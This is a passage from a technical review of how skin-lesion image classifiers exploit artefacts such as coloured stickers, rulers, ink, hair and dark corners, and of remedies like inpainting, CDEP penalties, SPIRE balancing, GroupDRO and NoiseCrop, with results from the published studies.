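Inserting a sticker into images of malignant lesions reduced the number that the original classifier detected from about 320 to 69, and lowered the predicted probability of cancer in 98.9% of the images. Removing stickers from benign images lowered the predicted probability of a benign lesion in 99.7% of them, but only 21.1% were then misclassified as malignant. The original classifier used the sticker in almost every image that had one, but most benign images contained enough other evidence for it to classify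 them correctly without the sticker.

Retraining nearly eliminated the changes in diagnosis caused by removing stickers from benign images, which now occurred in only 0.6% of them. It reduced the number of cancers missed because of stickers, but the retrained classifier still recognised only about 185 of the 361 malignant lesions with stickers, compared with 303 without them. A sticker would therefore still make it miss more than a third of the cancers it could otherwise detect.

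Little of this would have been visible in results on the full test set. The original classifier's specificity of 0.750 is an average over two groups. It correctly classified nearly all benign lesions with stickers, but only slightly more than half of those without. Retraining slightly raised overall specificity and slightly lowered sensitivity. Raising the threshold would have had the same kind of effect, so these changes are not evidence that either classifier is better at distinguishing benign from malignant lesions.

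### Why a classifier reacts to a sticker it never saw

Nauta and colleagues were surprised that inserting stickers caused large drops in the retrained classifier's predicted probabilities, since it had learned from images with the stickers removed. They first suspected that an inserted sticker hides useful evidence even when it doesn't cover the lesion. To check this, they inpainted exactly the area each inserted sticker had covered and ran the classifier again. The predicted probabilities stayed close to those for the untouched images, so the drops came from the sticker itself rather than the loss of the skin beneath it.

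They next suggest that a sticker has become out-of-distribution. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain counterexamples, pairs of images that differ only in the sticker force the sticker's weight, w₂, to zero. But if every sticker has been painted over, the sticker feature is zero in every training image, so w₂ has no effect on any training score. Training then leaves w₂ at its initial value, and the classifier learns neither to use stickers nor to ignore them.

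A real network responds to stickers through filters for strong colours and curved edges rather than through a separate input. The last layers weight these filters according to the other features in skin images that activate them. A sticker then produces a strong response that training had no chance to correct.

This explains why the classifier reacts to an inserted sticker, but not why it nearly always reacts in the same direction. The sticker lowered the retrained classifier's probability of cancer in 93.4% of the malignant images, whereas an unfamiliar object might be expected to raise the probability about as often as it lowers it. One possible reason is that some stickers survived the edit. Nauta and colleagues give no miss rate for the masks they reused. Plumb and colleagues built a separate sticker finder for the same archive and report that it found 86.7% of the stickers, with 99.0%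 of its detections correct. If the reused masks missed a similar share, the "sticker-free" training set still contained hundreds of visible stickers, all beside benign lesions. Nobody has tested this, and checking a random sample of the edited images by eye would be an easy first step.

### Whether the painted skin became a new shortcut

The inpainted ellipses are in exactly the same benign images that had stickers. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that they may have replaced one shortcut with another, but they find little evidence of it. Three checks using their results are less reassuring than that conclusion.

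The most informative check is to inpaint a random ellipse in each test image without stickers. If the retrained classifier had learned to associate painted skin with benign lesions, its predictions should move towards benign, and they do. Its sensitivity falls by 7.5 percentage points and its specificity rises by 4.6. The original classifier moves in the same direction, by 3.2 and 2.2 points. It had no inpainted images in its training set, so its shift must come from the unfamiliar fill or from the ellipse hiding evidence. In many of the images with the largest drops, the ellipse covered part of the lesion. But the retrained classifier's shift is about twice as large on both measures. With random inpainting, the original classifier missed about 16 more of the 492 malignant test images, and the retrained one missed about 37 more.

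A weak new shortcut would produce this excess. It could also arise if more of the retrained classifier's probabilities lay close to 0.4, since a small shift would then change more diagnoses. Nauta and colleagues' plots are consistent with both explanations, because most changes in probability are close to zero for both classifiers, with a slight tendency towards benign. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. Even if the new shortcut is real, its effect is about a tenth of the sticker's effect on the original classifier.

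A second check compares benign images that still have their stickers with the same images after inpainting. The retrained classifier correctly labelled 99.9% of the images with stickers and 99.3% of the inpainted ones, so it did not need the painted skin to call these lesions benign. But a visible sticker also pushes this classifier towards benign, as the malignant images show. Both versions of each image may therefore contain a cue for benign, so this comparison cannot rule out that the painted skin is such a cue.

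The control with the same inpainted areas is also a check, and the best designed of the three, because it puts inpainted skin in malignant images at plausible sticker positions. Predictions stayed close to those for the untouched images, but Nauta and colleagues show this only in plots, where a loss of a few points in sensitivity would be hard to see.

#### Why the sticker images are easier

In the table, the retrained classifier recognised 99.3% of benign lesions with an inpainted sticker, but only 58.6% of benign lesions that never had one. Much of this gap probably has a cause other than a new shortcut, because the original classifier, which had not learned from inpainted skin, shows a similar though smaller gap on the same two groups (78.8% against 53.7%). This fits the earlier suspicion that lesions beside stickers tend to be clearly benign.

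A different kind of classifier supports this. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained a network that detects typical image parts, called prototypes, and adds points for each one it finds. They counted a prototype as sticker-related if at least 20% of the places where the network found it overlapped with a sticker mask. They set the weights of all 43 such prototypes to zero, without retraining the network or editing its training images. The adapted network still recognised 99.9% of the benign lesions with stickers, compared with 93.8% of those without. It could not have learned to rely on painted-in skin, so the images with stickers must be easier for some other reason, unless the remaining prototypes still pick up traces of the stickers.

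The easier images may have more in common than showing harmless moles. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) applies a statistical test to classifiers trained on the archive and finds that they use the patient's age and skin colour as well as the coloured stickers. *RECOD Titans at ISIC Challenge 2017* (2017) reports a suspiciously large cluster of benign images in the archive, all from 15-year-old patients. It does not connect the cluster with stickers, but images from a single project can easily share an age group, a camera and a sticker, and covering the sticker would leave the other two cues in place.

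#### What a stronger classifier might learn

The frozen layers limit what the checks can reveal. VGG16 learned its convolutional filters from ImageNet, where detecting the faint traces of an inpainting network, such as slightly over-smooth skin, did not help classification. The layers that Nauta and colleagues trained can combine the responses of those filters but cannot create new filters. If all the layers were trained, they could develop filters for such traces, because the traces predict the label as well as the stickers did. Nauta and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated classifier might behave differently.

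PIP-Net gives some idea of how readily a more modern network learns a shortcut. It uses ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, with all layers trained. Inserting stickers into the same 361 malignant images reduced the share it recognised from 67.0% to 9.1%. It lost 86% of the lesions it had recognised before, compared with 78% for the original VGG16. No one has trained PIP-Net on the inpainted images, which would be the more direct test.

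As a precaution, Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set. Like the grey ovals, the inpainted areas, including those covering stickers, would have to be equally common in both classes.

### Penalties on the same archive

Rieger and colleagues left the stickers in the images and penalised the classifier for using them. Their method, CDEP, relies on an explanation technique called contextual decomposition. For a chosen set of pixels S, it splits the output of every layer into a part that comes from those pixels and a part that comes from everything else. At the last layer, the first part is β(S), the sticker's contribution to the score. Apart from a rescaling of β, training then minimises

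L = classification error + λ Σ |β(S)|

where the sum runs over the stickers in the training images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues requires derivatives of derivatives. Contextual decomposition measures the contribution of the whole sticker during the normal pass through the network. It also works with frozen early layers, which saves time and memory.

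Rieger and colleagues also used VGG16 with frozen convolutional layers. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one, and F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of malignant predictions that are correct. Both are averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, images without stickers | F1, images without stickers | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
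|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, sticker images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best in every column, but it beat discarding the sticker images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. Anyone who plans to cover stickers should therefore also test discarding those images, which Nauta and colleagues did not do. The gradient penalty may work better than its scores suggest, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it in small batches with a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

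The test images include no malignant lesion with a sticker, so these numbers don't measure whether CDEP would stop a sticker from causing the model to miss a melanoma. The evidence on that point comes from heatmaps, in which the sticker matters less after training with CDEP. Rieger and colleagues add that the effect seemed weaker for stickers close to skin colour.

#### Penalties and noise in one experiment

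In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared five penalties or rewards with Teso and Kersting's covering method under the same conditions. The covering method uses copies of images in which random pixel values replace the sticker. The classifier was again VGG16, and the researchers removed all images with stickers from the test set.

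No method improved on the unmodified classifier's accuracy of 88.4%. Accuracy was 87.5% with the noisy copies, 87.9% with CDEP and 88.1% with the gradient penalty. A version of that penalty based on GradCAM, a heatmap method, matched the unmodified classifier, and accuracy fell to 80.3% with the least stable penalty.

Friedrich and colleagues point to other shortcuts that may remain in the images, but the choice of test images could produce this result by itself. A classifier that labels every lesion with a sticker benign must still learn to classify the lesions without stickers, and the training set contains thousands of those. If the test set has only lesions without stickers, the classifier could rely on stickers without losing accuracy, so removing that reliance may not improve it. In their artificial datasets, by contrast, every test image contains the misleading patch in a random shade,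 and most of the methods greatly improved accuracy.

They also measured how much of the sticker area heatmaps highlighted. With GradCAM, the share was 35.2% for the unmodified classifier, 36.6% with noisy copies, 5.4% with CDEP and 0.9% with the penalty based on GradCAM itself. Two other kinds of heatmap also showed almost no change for the noisy copies. A penalty has an advantage in this comparison when it minimises the same kind of heatmap that the test uses, and one of the other heatmaps showed slightly more reliance on the sticker with CDEP than without it. Still, the results for the noisy copies fit the earlier point that such copies only dilute a shortcut.

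Covering was also more sensitive than the gradient penalty to incomplete masks. On small pictures of digits with a misleading grey square in one corner, complete masks raised accuracy by about 20 points with either the noisy copies or the gradient penalty. When the masks covered only the top half of each square, the gain from the noisy copies fell to 6.7 points, while the gain from the penalty was still 19.6. The uncovered half of the square still reveals the label in the noisy copies, whereas penalizing half the square apparently discourages the model from using any of it. This is another reason to widen the masks before covering stickers.

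### Pasting stickers beside malignant lesions

SPIRE, the balancing method of Plumb and colleagues, supplies the examples that inpainting alone leaves out. Covering or adding a sticker cannot change a diagnosis, so they used the scheme from their runway experiment, with stickers in place of planes. With the image counts of Nauta and colleagues, this would give the following training set:

| Kind of image | Benign | Malignant | Share malignant |
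|---|---|---|---|
| Original with sticker | 8,973 | 0 | 0% |
| Original without sticker | 10,325 | 2,506 | 19.5% |
| Sticker covered | 8,973 | 0 | 0% |
| Sticker pasted in | 10,325 | 2,506 | 19.5% |

Malignant lesions make up 11.5% of the images with a visible sticker, real or pasted, and the same share of those without one. The classifier now trains on thousands of stickers beside malignant lesions, and a visible sticker no longer helps it predict the label. However, the covered areas still reveal the label, as they did with the runways.

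To find the stickers without outlining thousands of them by hand, Plumb and colleagues sorted image segments into nine clusters by colour and identified the sticker clusters by eye. They then retrained a ResNet-18 eight times and measured average precision on the images as collected and on a balanced mix in which stickers are equally common in both classes.

| Measure | Before | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
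| Average precision, images as collected | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Average precision, balanced | 71.0 | 76.4 |

The balanced mix requires malignant lesions with stickers, and the archive has too few for a reliable test. Plumb and colleagues therefore used edited images for that group and warn that this may affect the balanced score. The concern is greater for their method, SPIRE, than for the tests of Nauta and colleagues, because SPIRE's classifier had trained on pasted stickers and theirs had not. SPIRE's classifier could learn to ignore pasted stickers while still treating photographed ones as evidence that a lesion is benign. It would then pass the test but fail in a clinic that uses real stickers.

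Two results do not depend on pasted stickers. The score on the images as collected changed by far less than the variation between runs. The accuracy gap between benign lesions with and without stickers shrank by 39%, which suggests that the classifier relied less on the stickers. The gap is an imperfect measure because the lesions with stickers seem to be easier to classify anyway. A rival method, which splits the network's features into two groups, shrank the gap by 61% but lowered average precision on the images as collected to 70.7.

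### Why the results do not give a ranking

All five studies use the same archive, but they differ in almost everything else:

| Study | Classifier | Remedy | Malignant test images with stickers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, inpainting | VGG16, frozen filters | Inpaint stickers | 361, inserted | Sensitivity with stickers 0.191 → 0.512 |
| Nauta and colleagues, PIP-Net | ConvNeXt, all layers trained | Switch off sticker prototypes | The same 361 | Sensitivity with stickers 0.091 → 0.657 |
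| Rieger and colleagues | VGG16, frozen filters | CDEP penalty | None | AUC without stickers 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | VGG16 | Penalties, rewards or noisy copies | None | Accuracy without stickers 88.4% → 80.3–88.4% |
| Plumb and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Cover and paste stickers | Edited images | Balanced average precision 71.0 → 76.4 |

Even the two studies with the most similar classifiers had different baseline performance. Nauta and colleagues followed the published code of Rieger and colleagues, but their original classifier had an AUC of 0.89 on all images, while Rieger and colleagues' had 0.93. That difference is larger than any gain from CDEP. The two studies used different image sizes and apparently different learning rates. Nauta and colleagues used 0.00001, while Rieger and colleagues report 0.01 for their main experiments.

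Only the first two rows use the same malignant test images, so they allow the closest comparison. After the remedy, a sticker lowered PIP-Net's sensitivity by 3.6 points, from 69.3% to 65.7%, and the retrained VGG16's by 32.7 points. Switching off the prototypes therefore removed much more of the reliance on stickers than inpainting did. But on the same lesions without stickers, the retrained VGG16 detected 83.9%, compared with PIP-Net's 69.3%, partly because of its lower threshold. A clinic that never uses stickers would therefore have missed fewer cancers with the retrained VGG16, but would have had many more false alarms.

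## Rulers, ink, hair and dark corners in skin images

Stickers are fairly easy to cover because they are brightly coloured, lie near the edge of the picture, and in the skin archive appear only beside benign lesions. Other objects in dermoscopy images are harder to handle because they accompany both benign and malignant lesions and often lie on the lesion itself. Papers on skin images call all such objects artefacts, a wider use of the word than in Plumb and colleagues' work, where it means traces of editing.

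### How the artefacts get into the picture

Dark corners come from the dermatoscope, the magnifier that a doctor presses against the skin. Its lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, so the corners stay black unless the doctor zooms in. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, point out that the doctor may not be able to zoom in on a large lesion without losing part of it from the frame. Since large lesions are more suspicious, this may help explain why dark corners often accompany melanoma. Pewton and colleagues started with equal numbers of images of melanomas and other lesions, and their counts imply that about 42% of the melanoma images had dark corners, compared with 12% of the others.

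Doctors outline areas of interest on the skin in ink before taking the photograph, and they include rulers to record the size of the lesion. Hair also appears in the image unless someone shaves it off first.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, give the most recent counts. They cover the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 dataset, a later selection from the archive that also supplied the sticker images. Wegley and colleagues drew the masks for ink and dark corners by hand, and used a segmentation network with manual corrections for hair and rulers. The correlations in the table come from *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022), which used classifiers to label the artefacts in about four fifths of the same dataset. A positive correlation means that the artefact is more common in images of melanomas.

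| Artefact | Images in ISIC 2019 | Share | Correlation with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 9,187 | 36% | 0.12 |
| Ruler | 3,445 | 14% | 0.14 |
| Ink | 621 | 2.5% | 0.02 |
| Hair | no count | – | −0.10 |

If a fifth of the images in a dataset show melanomas and a fifth contain a ruler, a correlation of 0.14 means that rulers appear in 31% of the melanoma images and 17% of the others. A ruler is then a useful clue, but much less reliable than a sticker.

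Whether rulers are associated with benign or malignant lesions can also differ between collections. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023) cites earlier research that linked rulers to benign lesions. Anyone who plans to cover rulers should therefore first count them in each class of their own training set.

The ruler count is uncertain too. *GraphDerm* (Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2025) screened the same 25,331 images and kept 19,627 as free of rulers, which leaves 5,704 with rulers. If that higher count is right, the 2026 masks would miss the rulers in about two in five of those images.

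### Ink and a classifier already on the market

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how marks in gentian violet, a surgical ink, affected a classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and significantly lowered the classifier's specificity. Such false positives can lead to unnecessary biopsies, whereas stickers can make a classifier miss a cancer.

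Other artefacts have similar effects on trained classifiers. According to *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026), Winkler's group found that scale bars at the edge of the image also increase false alarms. Pewton and colleagues report that Sies and colleagues tested another market-approved classifier, Moleanalyzer-Pro, and found that small and medium dark corners made little difference but large ones significantly lowered its specificity. None of these experiments retrained the classifier, so they show that artefacts can mislead it, but not whether covering the artefacts in the training images would have helped.

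### Seven artefacts with weak correlations

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 images from the archive and 872 from an atlas for training dermatologists. Besides the four in the table, they recorded patches stuck to the skin, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that doctors put under the lens. None of the seven correlated strongly with the diagnosis. They suggest that networks may add up many weak clues, but think the bias more likely comes from differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

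However, an artefact can correlate only weakly with a diagnosis even when every image containing it has that diagnosis. In the image counts of Nauta and colleagues, every image with a sticker is benign, yet the correlation between stickers and malignancy is only −0.30, because most benign images have no sticker. The effect is stronger for rare artefacts. If a fifth of the images were melanomas and all of the 2.5% with ink were among them, the correlation would still be only about 0.32. A correlation table is therefore a poor guide to which artefacts can be ignored.

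Networks can detect the artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, and on images from the archive the AUCs ranged from 85 to 98, where 50 is chance. When black boxes covered 90% of the pixels, the AUCs still ranged from 71 to 98.

The researchers then tried to make a diagnostic network ignore the artefacts without changing any pixels. In their method, called Learning Not to Learn, small additional networks learn to detect each artefact from the main network's internal features. Training reverses the feedback from these networks, so the main network changes its features to make the artefacts harder to detect.

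The researchers tested their method on trap sets, a difficult split of the images that strengthens the link between artefacts and diagnosis in the training images and reverses it in the test images, so a network that relies on the artefacts gives wrong answers. They compared the method with a fill that replaces everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The scores below are AUCs for a ResNet-18.

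| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopy | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Background replaced | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| Learning Not to Learn | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |

The unchanged network did worse than guessing on the trap test, and Learning Not to Learn raised it only to about the level of guessing. The fill did much better on the trap test but slightly worse on the atlas. With Inception-v4, a larger network, the fill raised the trap score only from 52.6 to 55.8 and lowered the atlas score by 6 points. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that editing the background is not enough, because hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion.

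### Inpainting dark corners

Dark corners are a better candidate for inpainting, since they usually cover no part of the lesion. Pewton and colleagues built a dataset to test this. It has 6,126 images without dark corners for training and validation, and 4,124 test images that all have them. Each part is half melanomas and half other lesions.

They trained an Inception-ResNet-v2 on the clean images and applied it to the test images before and after inpainting the corners. They used two classical methods from OpenCV, the fast marching method and one based on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They also trained two further networks on the same images with artificial dark corners added, either with a hard edge or with a blurred one that looks more realistic. These are the results for the 846 test images with large corners:

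| Training images | Corners in test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Visible | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Clean | Inpainted, Navier–Stokes | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Clean | Inpainted, fast marching | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Hard-edged corners added | Visible | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Hard-edged corners added | Inpainted, fast marching | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Blurred corners added | Visible | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
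| Blurred corners added | Inpainted, fast marching | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the network labelled almost every lesion with large corners as melanoma, although it had never seen a dark corner in training. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the network may have treated the corners as pigment. Nauta and colleagues' classifier also reacted to stickers after being retrained on images without them. Removing every image with an artefact from the training set therefore does not teach a classifier to ignore that artefact.

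Inpainting the corners made the network much better at recognising harmless lesions but also made it miss more melanomas. With the fast marching method, it missed about 118 of the 423 melanomas, compared with about 4 before. Much of this change was a shift from false positives to false negatives, but the network also got better at telling melanomas from harmless lesions. Its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold for calling a lesion malignant, rose from 0.58 to 0.68. With small corners, inpainting made almost no difference.

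Pewton and colleagues recommend adding artificial corners to the training images rather than inpainting real ones, mainly because specificity rose. Their AUCs support this for small and medium corners. For medium corners, training with blurred corners gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for training on clean images and inpainting. For large corners, inpainting did better, and combining it with hard-edged corners in training did best. The network trained on blurred corners missed 61% of the melanomas with large corners, which would be unacceptable in a clinic whatever its specificity.

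None of these networks trained on inpainted images, so the experiment does not show whether the fill would become a new shortcut. It might well become one, because the dark corners it replaces appear much more often with melanomas.

When Pewton and colleagues increased the contrast in the dark corners, they found faint patterns spreading outwards from the edge of the lens, probably light from the dermatoscope's built-in lamps. These patterns vary with the device and its settings, so a network might use them to recognise where an image came from. Covering the whole corner would remove the patterns, but brightening it would make them easier to see.

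### Noise around the lesion, at test time only

Bissoto and colleagues returned to the problem in 2022 with a method that has a training stage and a covering stage. For training, they grouped the images by diagnosis and by which of the seven artefacts each contained. There are 2 × 2⁷ = 256 possible groups, of which more than 90 occurred in the training set. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. They used GroupDRO, which instead minimises

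the largest value, over all groups, of the average error within the group

A network that relies on rulers to detect melanoma does badly on benign lesions with rulers, and GroupDRO gives that group more weight during training, even if the group is small.

The covering stage, NoiseCrop, applies only to the images that the finished network has to diagnose:

1. Outline the lesion, by hand or with a segmentation network.
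2. Widen the outline to its convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would take around it, so that small errors in the outline matter less.
3. Replace every pixel outside with random colour values between 0 and 255.
4. Crop the image and enlarge it until the lesion fills the frame, which also removes information about the lesion's size.

On the most heavily biased trap set, a ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.58 with ordinary training and 0.68 with GroupDRO. Adding NoiseCrop raised the GroupDRO score to 0.74. NoiseCrop alone raised the ordinarily trained network's score to more than 0.72 without retraining. The network had evidently learned useful lesion features, but the artefacts outweighed them when both were visible.

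These gains mostly disappeared on images from other sources. Bissoto and colleagues tried four outside collections:

| Collection | Artefacts it shares with the training images | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | Ink, hair | GroupDRO with NoiseCrop |
| PH2 | Dark corners, hair | GroupDRO without NoiseCrop |
| Derm7pt, ordinary photographs | Hair; rulers of another style | GroupDRO without NoiseCrop, after heavily biased training |
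| Derm7pt, dermoscopy | Hair, a few dark corners; rulers of another style | Neither |

They explain the GroupDRO results by suggesting that the network learned from the groups to ignore particular artefacts, not to rely on the lesion in general. It would then cope with the dark corners in PH2, which resemble those it trained on, but would not have learned to ignore the unfamiliar rulers in Derm7pt.

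This doesn't explain why scores fell on three of the four collections, since NoiseCrop hides any ruler outside the lesion, whether familiar or unfamiliar. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the ordinary scores were too optimistic because the networks were using other background clues, which NoiseCrop removes. They consider it unlikely that the noise itself lowered the scores, since NoiseCrop gave their best results on ISIC 2019. That argument is not very strong, because on the heavily biased trap sets, covering the background also hides clues that point to the wrong diagnosis, and this benefit could easily outweigh any harm from the noise. Jain and colleagues found that random colours disturbed a ResNet-50, the same type of network, about as much as black patches did. Training on the noisy images as well would help to distinguish the two explanations.

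The crop may also have removed valid evidence. Bissoto and colleagues discard lesion size because photographers follow no common scale, which makes size in pixels unreliable. But size in millimetres matters for diagnosis.

### Digital hair removal

Hair needs a different mask from the other artefacts because it is thin and can cross the image anywhere. DullRazor, a widely used program, finds hair by converting the image to grey, applying a black-hat transform, and marking every pixel where the result exceeds a threshold. It then fills the marked pixels using the skin or lesion around them.

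The black-hat transform finds dark structures that are narrower than a chosen window. It replaces each pixel with the brightest value in the window around it, then replaces each result with the darkest value in its window, and subtracts the original image. For example, a row of pixels crossing a dark hair on pale skin might have the values 200, 200, 60, 200, 200. With a three-pixel window, the first two steps turn the whole row into 200, and the subtraction leaves 0, 0, 140, 0, 0, which marks the hair.

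A thin brown line in a mole gives a similar result. For the values 130, 130, 90, 130, 130, the transform gives 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. Any threshold below 40 would remove this line along with the hair. Many moles have a network of such pigment lines, and doctors use its appearance in diagnosis.

Pritam, O and Jain (2025), in *SkinGenBench*, measured how hair removal affects classification. They used 14,116 images of five kinds of lesion and trained five networks on them, with and without hair removal by DullRazor. The table shows the results for melanoma.

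| Network | F1, original | F1, hair removed | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, hair removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.635 | 0.577 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.736 | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.693 |
| VGG16 | 0.674 | 0.643 | 0.633 | 0.610 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.740 | 0.727 | 0.687 | 0.671 |

All five networks did worse after hair removal. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so the smaller drops could be chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop in all five. When the researchers added artificial melanoma images to the training set, hair removal still lowered F1 in four of the five networks with either of the two image generators they used.

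Pritam and colleagues suspect that DullRazor removes useful texture, as in the example of the pigment line. The model may instead have used hair as a shortcut, since hair is somewhat more common beside benign lesions in ISIC 2019, which shares many images with their dataset. Removing that shortcut should also lower scores on test images from the same source, and the lower score would then be a more accurate measure of how well the model classifies the lesions themselves. A trap set in which hair accompanies melanoma would distinguish between the two explanations, but Pritam and colleagues did not use one.

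Newer programs find hair with a trained network, but they make mistakes too. Wegley and colleagues report that their program, ChimeraNet, classifies 98% of pixels correctly. This figure overstates how well it finds hair, since most pixels contain none. A stricter measure divides the area that both the program and a person marked as hair by the area that either of them marked. ChimeraNet scores 0.65 on this measure, so about a third of the combined area is hair it missed or skin it marked by mistake.

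### Evidence lost under the fill

Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, say that black frames, pen marks and hair are very difficult to remove, especially where they lie on the lesion. There, the filled-in pixels are only estimates of what the doctor wants to see. Suppose a hair three pixels wide covers the border between skin with a brightness of 200 and a mole with a brightness of 90. Linear interpolation fills the gap with 173, 145 and 118, a gradual transition, but the real border may have been sharp and could have been anywhere under the hair. An irregular border is a warning sign of melanoma, so smoothing the border wherever a hair crosses it can make a malignant lesion look more harmless.

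A trained inpainting network could paint a sharp border instead, but the border's position would still be a guess. The same problem arises when ink runs across a lesion or when a large lesion extends into a dark corner. Pewton and colleagues noticed a few of these dark-corner cases and recommend studying them separately.

Rulers are different because they show a lesion's size, which is medically relevant. Doctors are particularly concerned about lesions more than 6 millimetres across, and a photograph alone does not show the scale. Suppose two lesions are both 300 pixels wide. If the millimetre marks are 40 pixels apart in one image and 60 in the other, the lesions are 7.5 and 5 millimetres wide. If the rulers were inpainted, nobody could tell from the images which lesion was larger.

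GraphDerm extracts this information automatically. One network outlines the ruler and another outlines the lesion. The program then calculates how often two ruler pixels lie a given distance apart:

ξ(Δ) = (1/A) Σ δ(x) δ(x + Δ)

Here δ is 1 at ruler pixels and 0 elsewhere, A is the area of the image, and the sum runs over all positions x. The result has peaks at multiples of the spacing between the marks, and a small network converts these peaks into pixels per millimetre. Its average error was 1.5 pixels. If the true scale were 40 pixels per millimetre, an error of that size would make the 7.5-millimetre lesion measure between 7.2 and 7.8 millimetres. But Yousefzadeh and colleagues trained these steps on artificial rulers and have not checked the scale against expert measurements on real ones.

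They then linked 2,166 images in a network of similar cases, so that the diagnosis of one lesion could draw on others like it. The AUC rose from 0.944 for the images alone to 0.981. The ruler's contribution is unclear, because the links were also based on the patient's age and sex, the site on the body and the image's source dataset. The source dataset is itself a likely shortcut, since hospitals contribute different mixtures of diagnoses.

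GraphDerm suggests that it would be better to measure the lesion before covering the ruler, then give the classifier the size as a separate number. The classifier would then have the valid information from the ruler without seeing the ruler itself. However, if only some images had a size, a missing number would still indicate that there had been no ruler.

### Adding artefacts instead of removing them

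Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues leave the artefacts in place and insert more at random during training. They copied rulers from other photographs, and they trained with six kinds of black frame and tested with five others. They also inserted glasses into photographs of faces, where glasses were a shortcut for gender. To measure reliance on an artefact, they inserted it into every test image and counted how many predictions changed. Training with random insertion reduced the number of changes by a factor of between two and more than fifty, with a negligible increase in errors.

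Random insertion weakens a shortcut but does not remove it. Take the earlier example, in which rulers appear in 31% of melanoma images and 17% of the others, and melanomas make up a fifth of the total. Inserting rulers with the same probability in both classes gives these shares:

| Probability of inserting a ruler | Melanomas among images with a ruler | Melanomas among images without |
|---|---|---|
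| 0% | 31% | 17% |
| 25% | 24% | 17% |
| 50% | 22% | 17% |
| 75% | 21% | 17% |

Inserting rulers with even a low probability removes much of the difference in how often they appear in benign and malignant images, and it hides no part of the lesion if the ruler is placed beside it. Adding rulers only to benign images, at a rate of about 17% of those without one, would remove the difference completely, but every inserted ruler would then indicate a benign lesion. Inserting rulers equally in both classes avoids this. However, as with SPIRE's pasted stickers, a network that can distinguish inserted rulers from photographed ones could still treat the photographed ones as a sign of malignancy.

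More realistic artefacts would make the two harder to tell apart. OASIS, from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, builds a three-dimensional model of skin with a lesion and places the ruler, colour chart or dark frame in the scene before rendering the image. It can also generate hair and blood vessels. The same light falls on the skin and the artefact, and the program can render each scene with and without the artefact.

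Such pairs allow a direct test of inpainting, because the true content behind the artefact is known. Sizikova and colleagues filled in dark corners with the two classical methods that Pewton and colleagues used. As the corners grew from tiny to medium, the squared error of the fast marching method more than doubled. Sizikova and colleagues also used the pairs to train a diffusion model to edit real photographs. It removed frames, hair and blood vessels well but was less successful with rulers and colour charts.

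Nobody has yet shown that OASIS makes diagnosis more reliable. Its simulated lesions do not represent particular diseases, so Sizikova and colleagues tested only whether the images help a network outline lesions. The images helped on darker skin but made no significant difference on lighter skin. For diagnosis, the diffusion model may be more useful than the simulated images, because it can add a ruler or a frame to a real photograph whose diagnosis is known.

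The OASIS placement rules would need to change for use in a training set. OASIS adds rulers, charts and frames only when the lesion is small, to avoid covering it. Under the same rule, these artefacts would appear only with small lesions, which are more often benign, so a ruler would again help to predict the diagnosis even if both classes went through the same procedure.

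## Hiding everything but the lesion, the lungs or the optic disc

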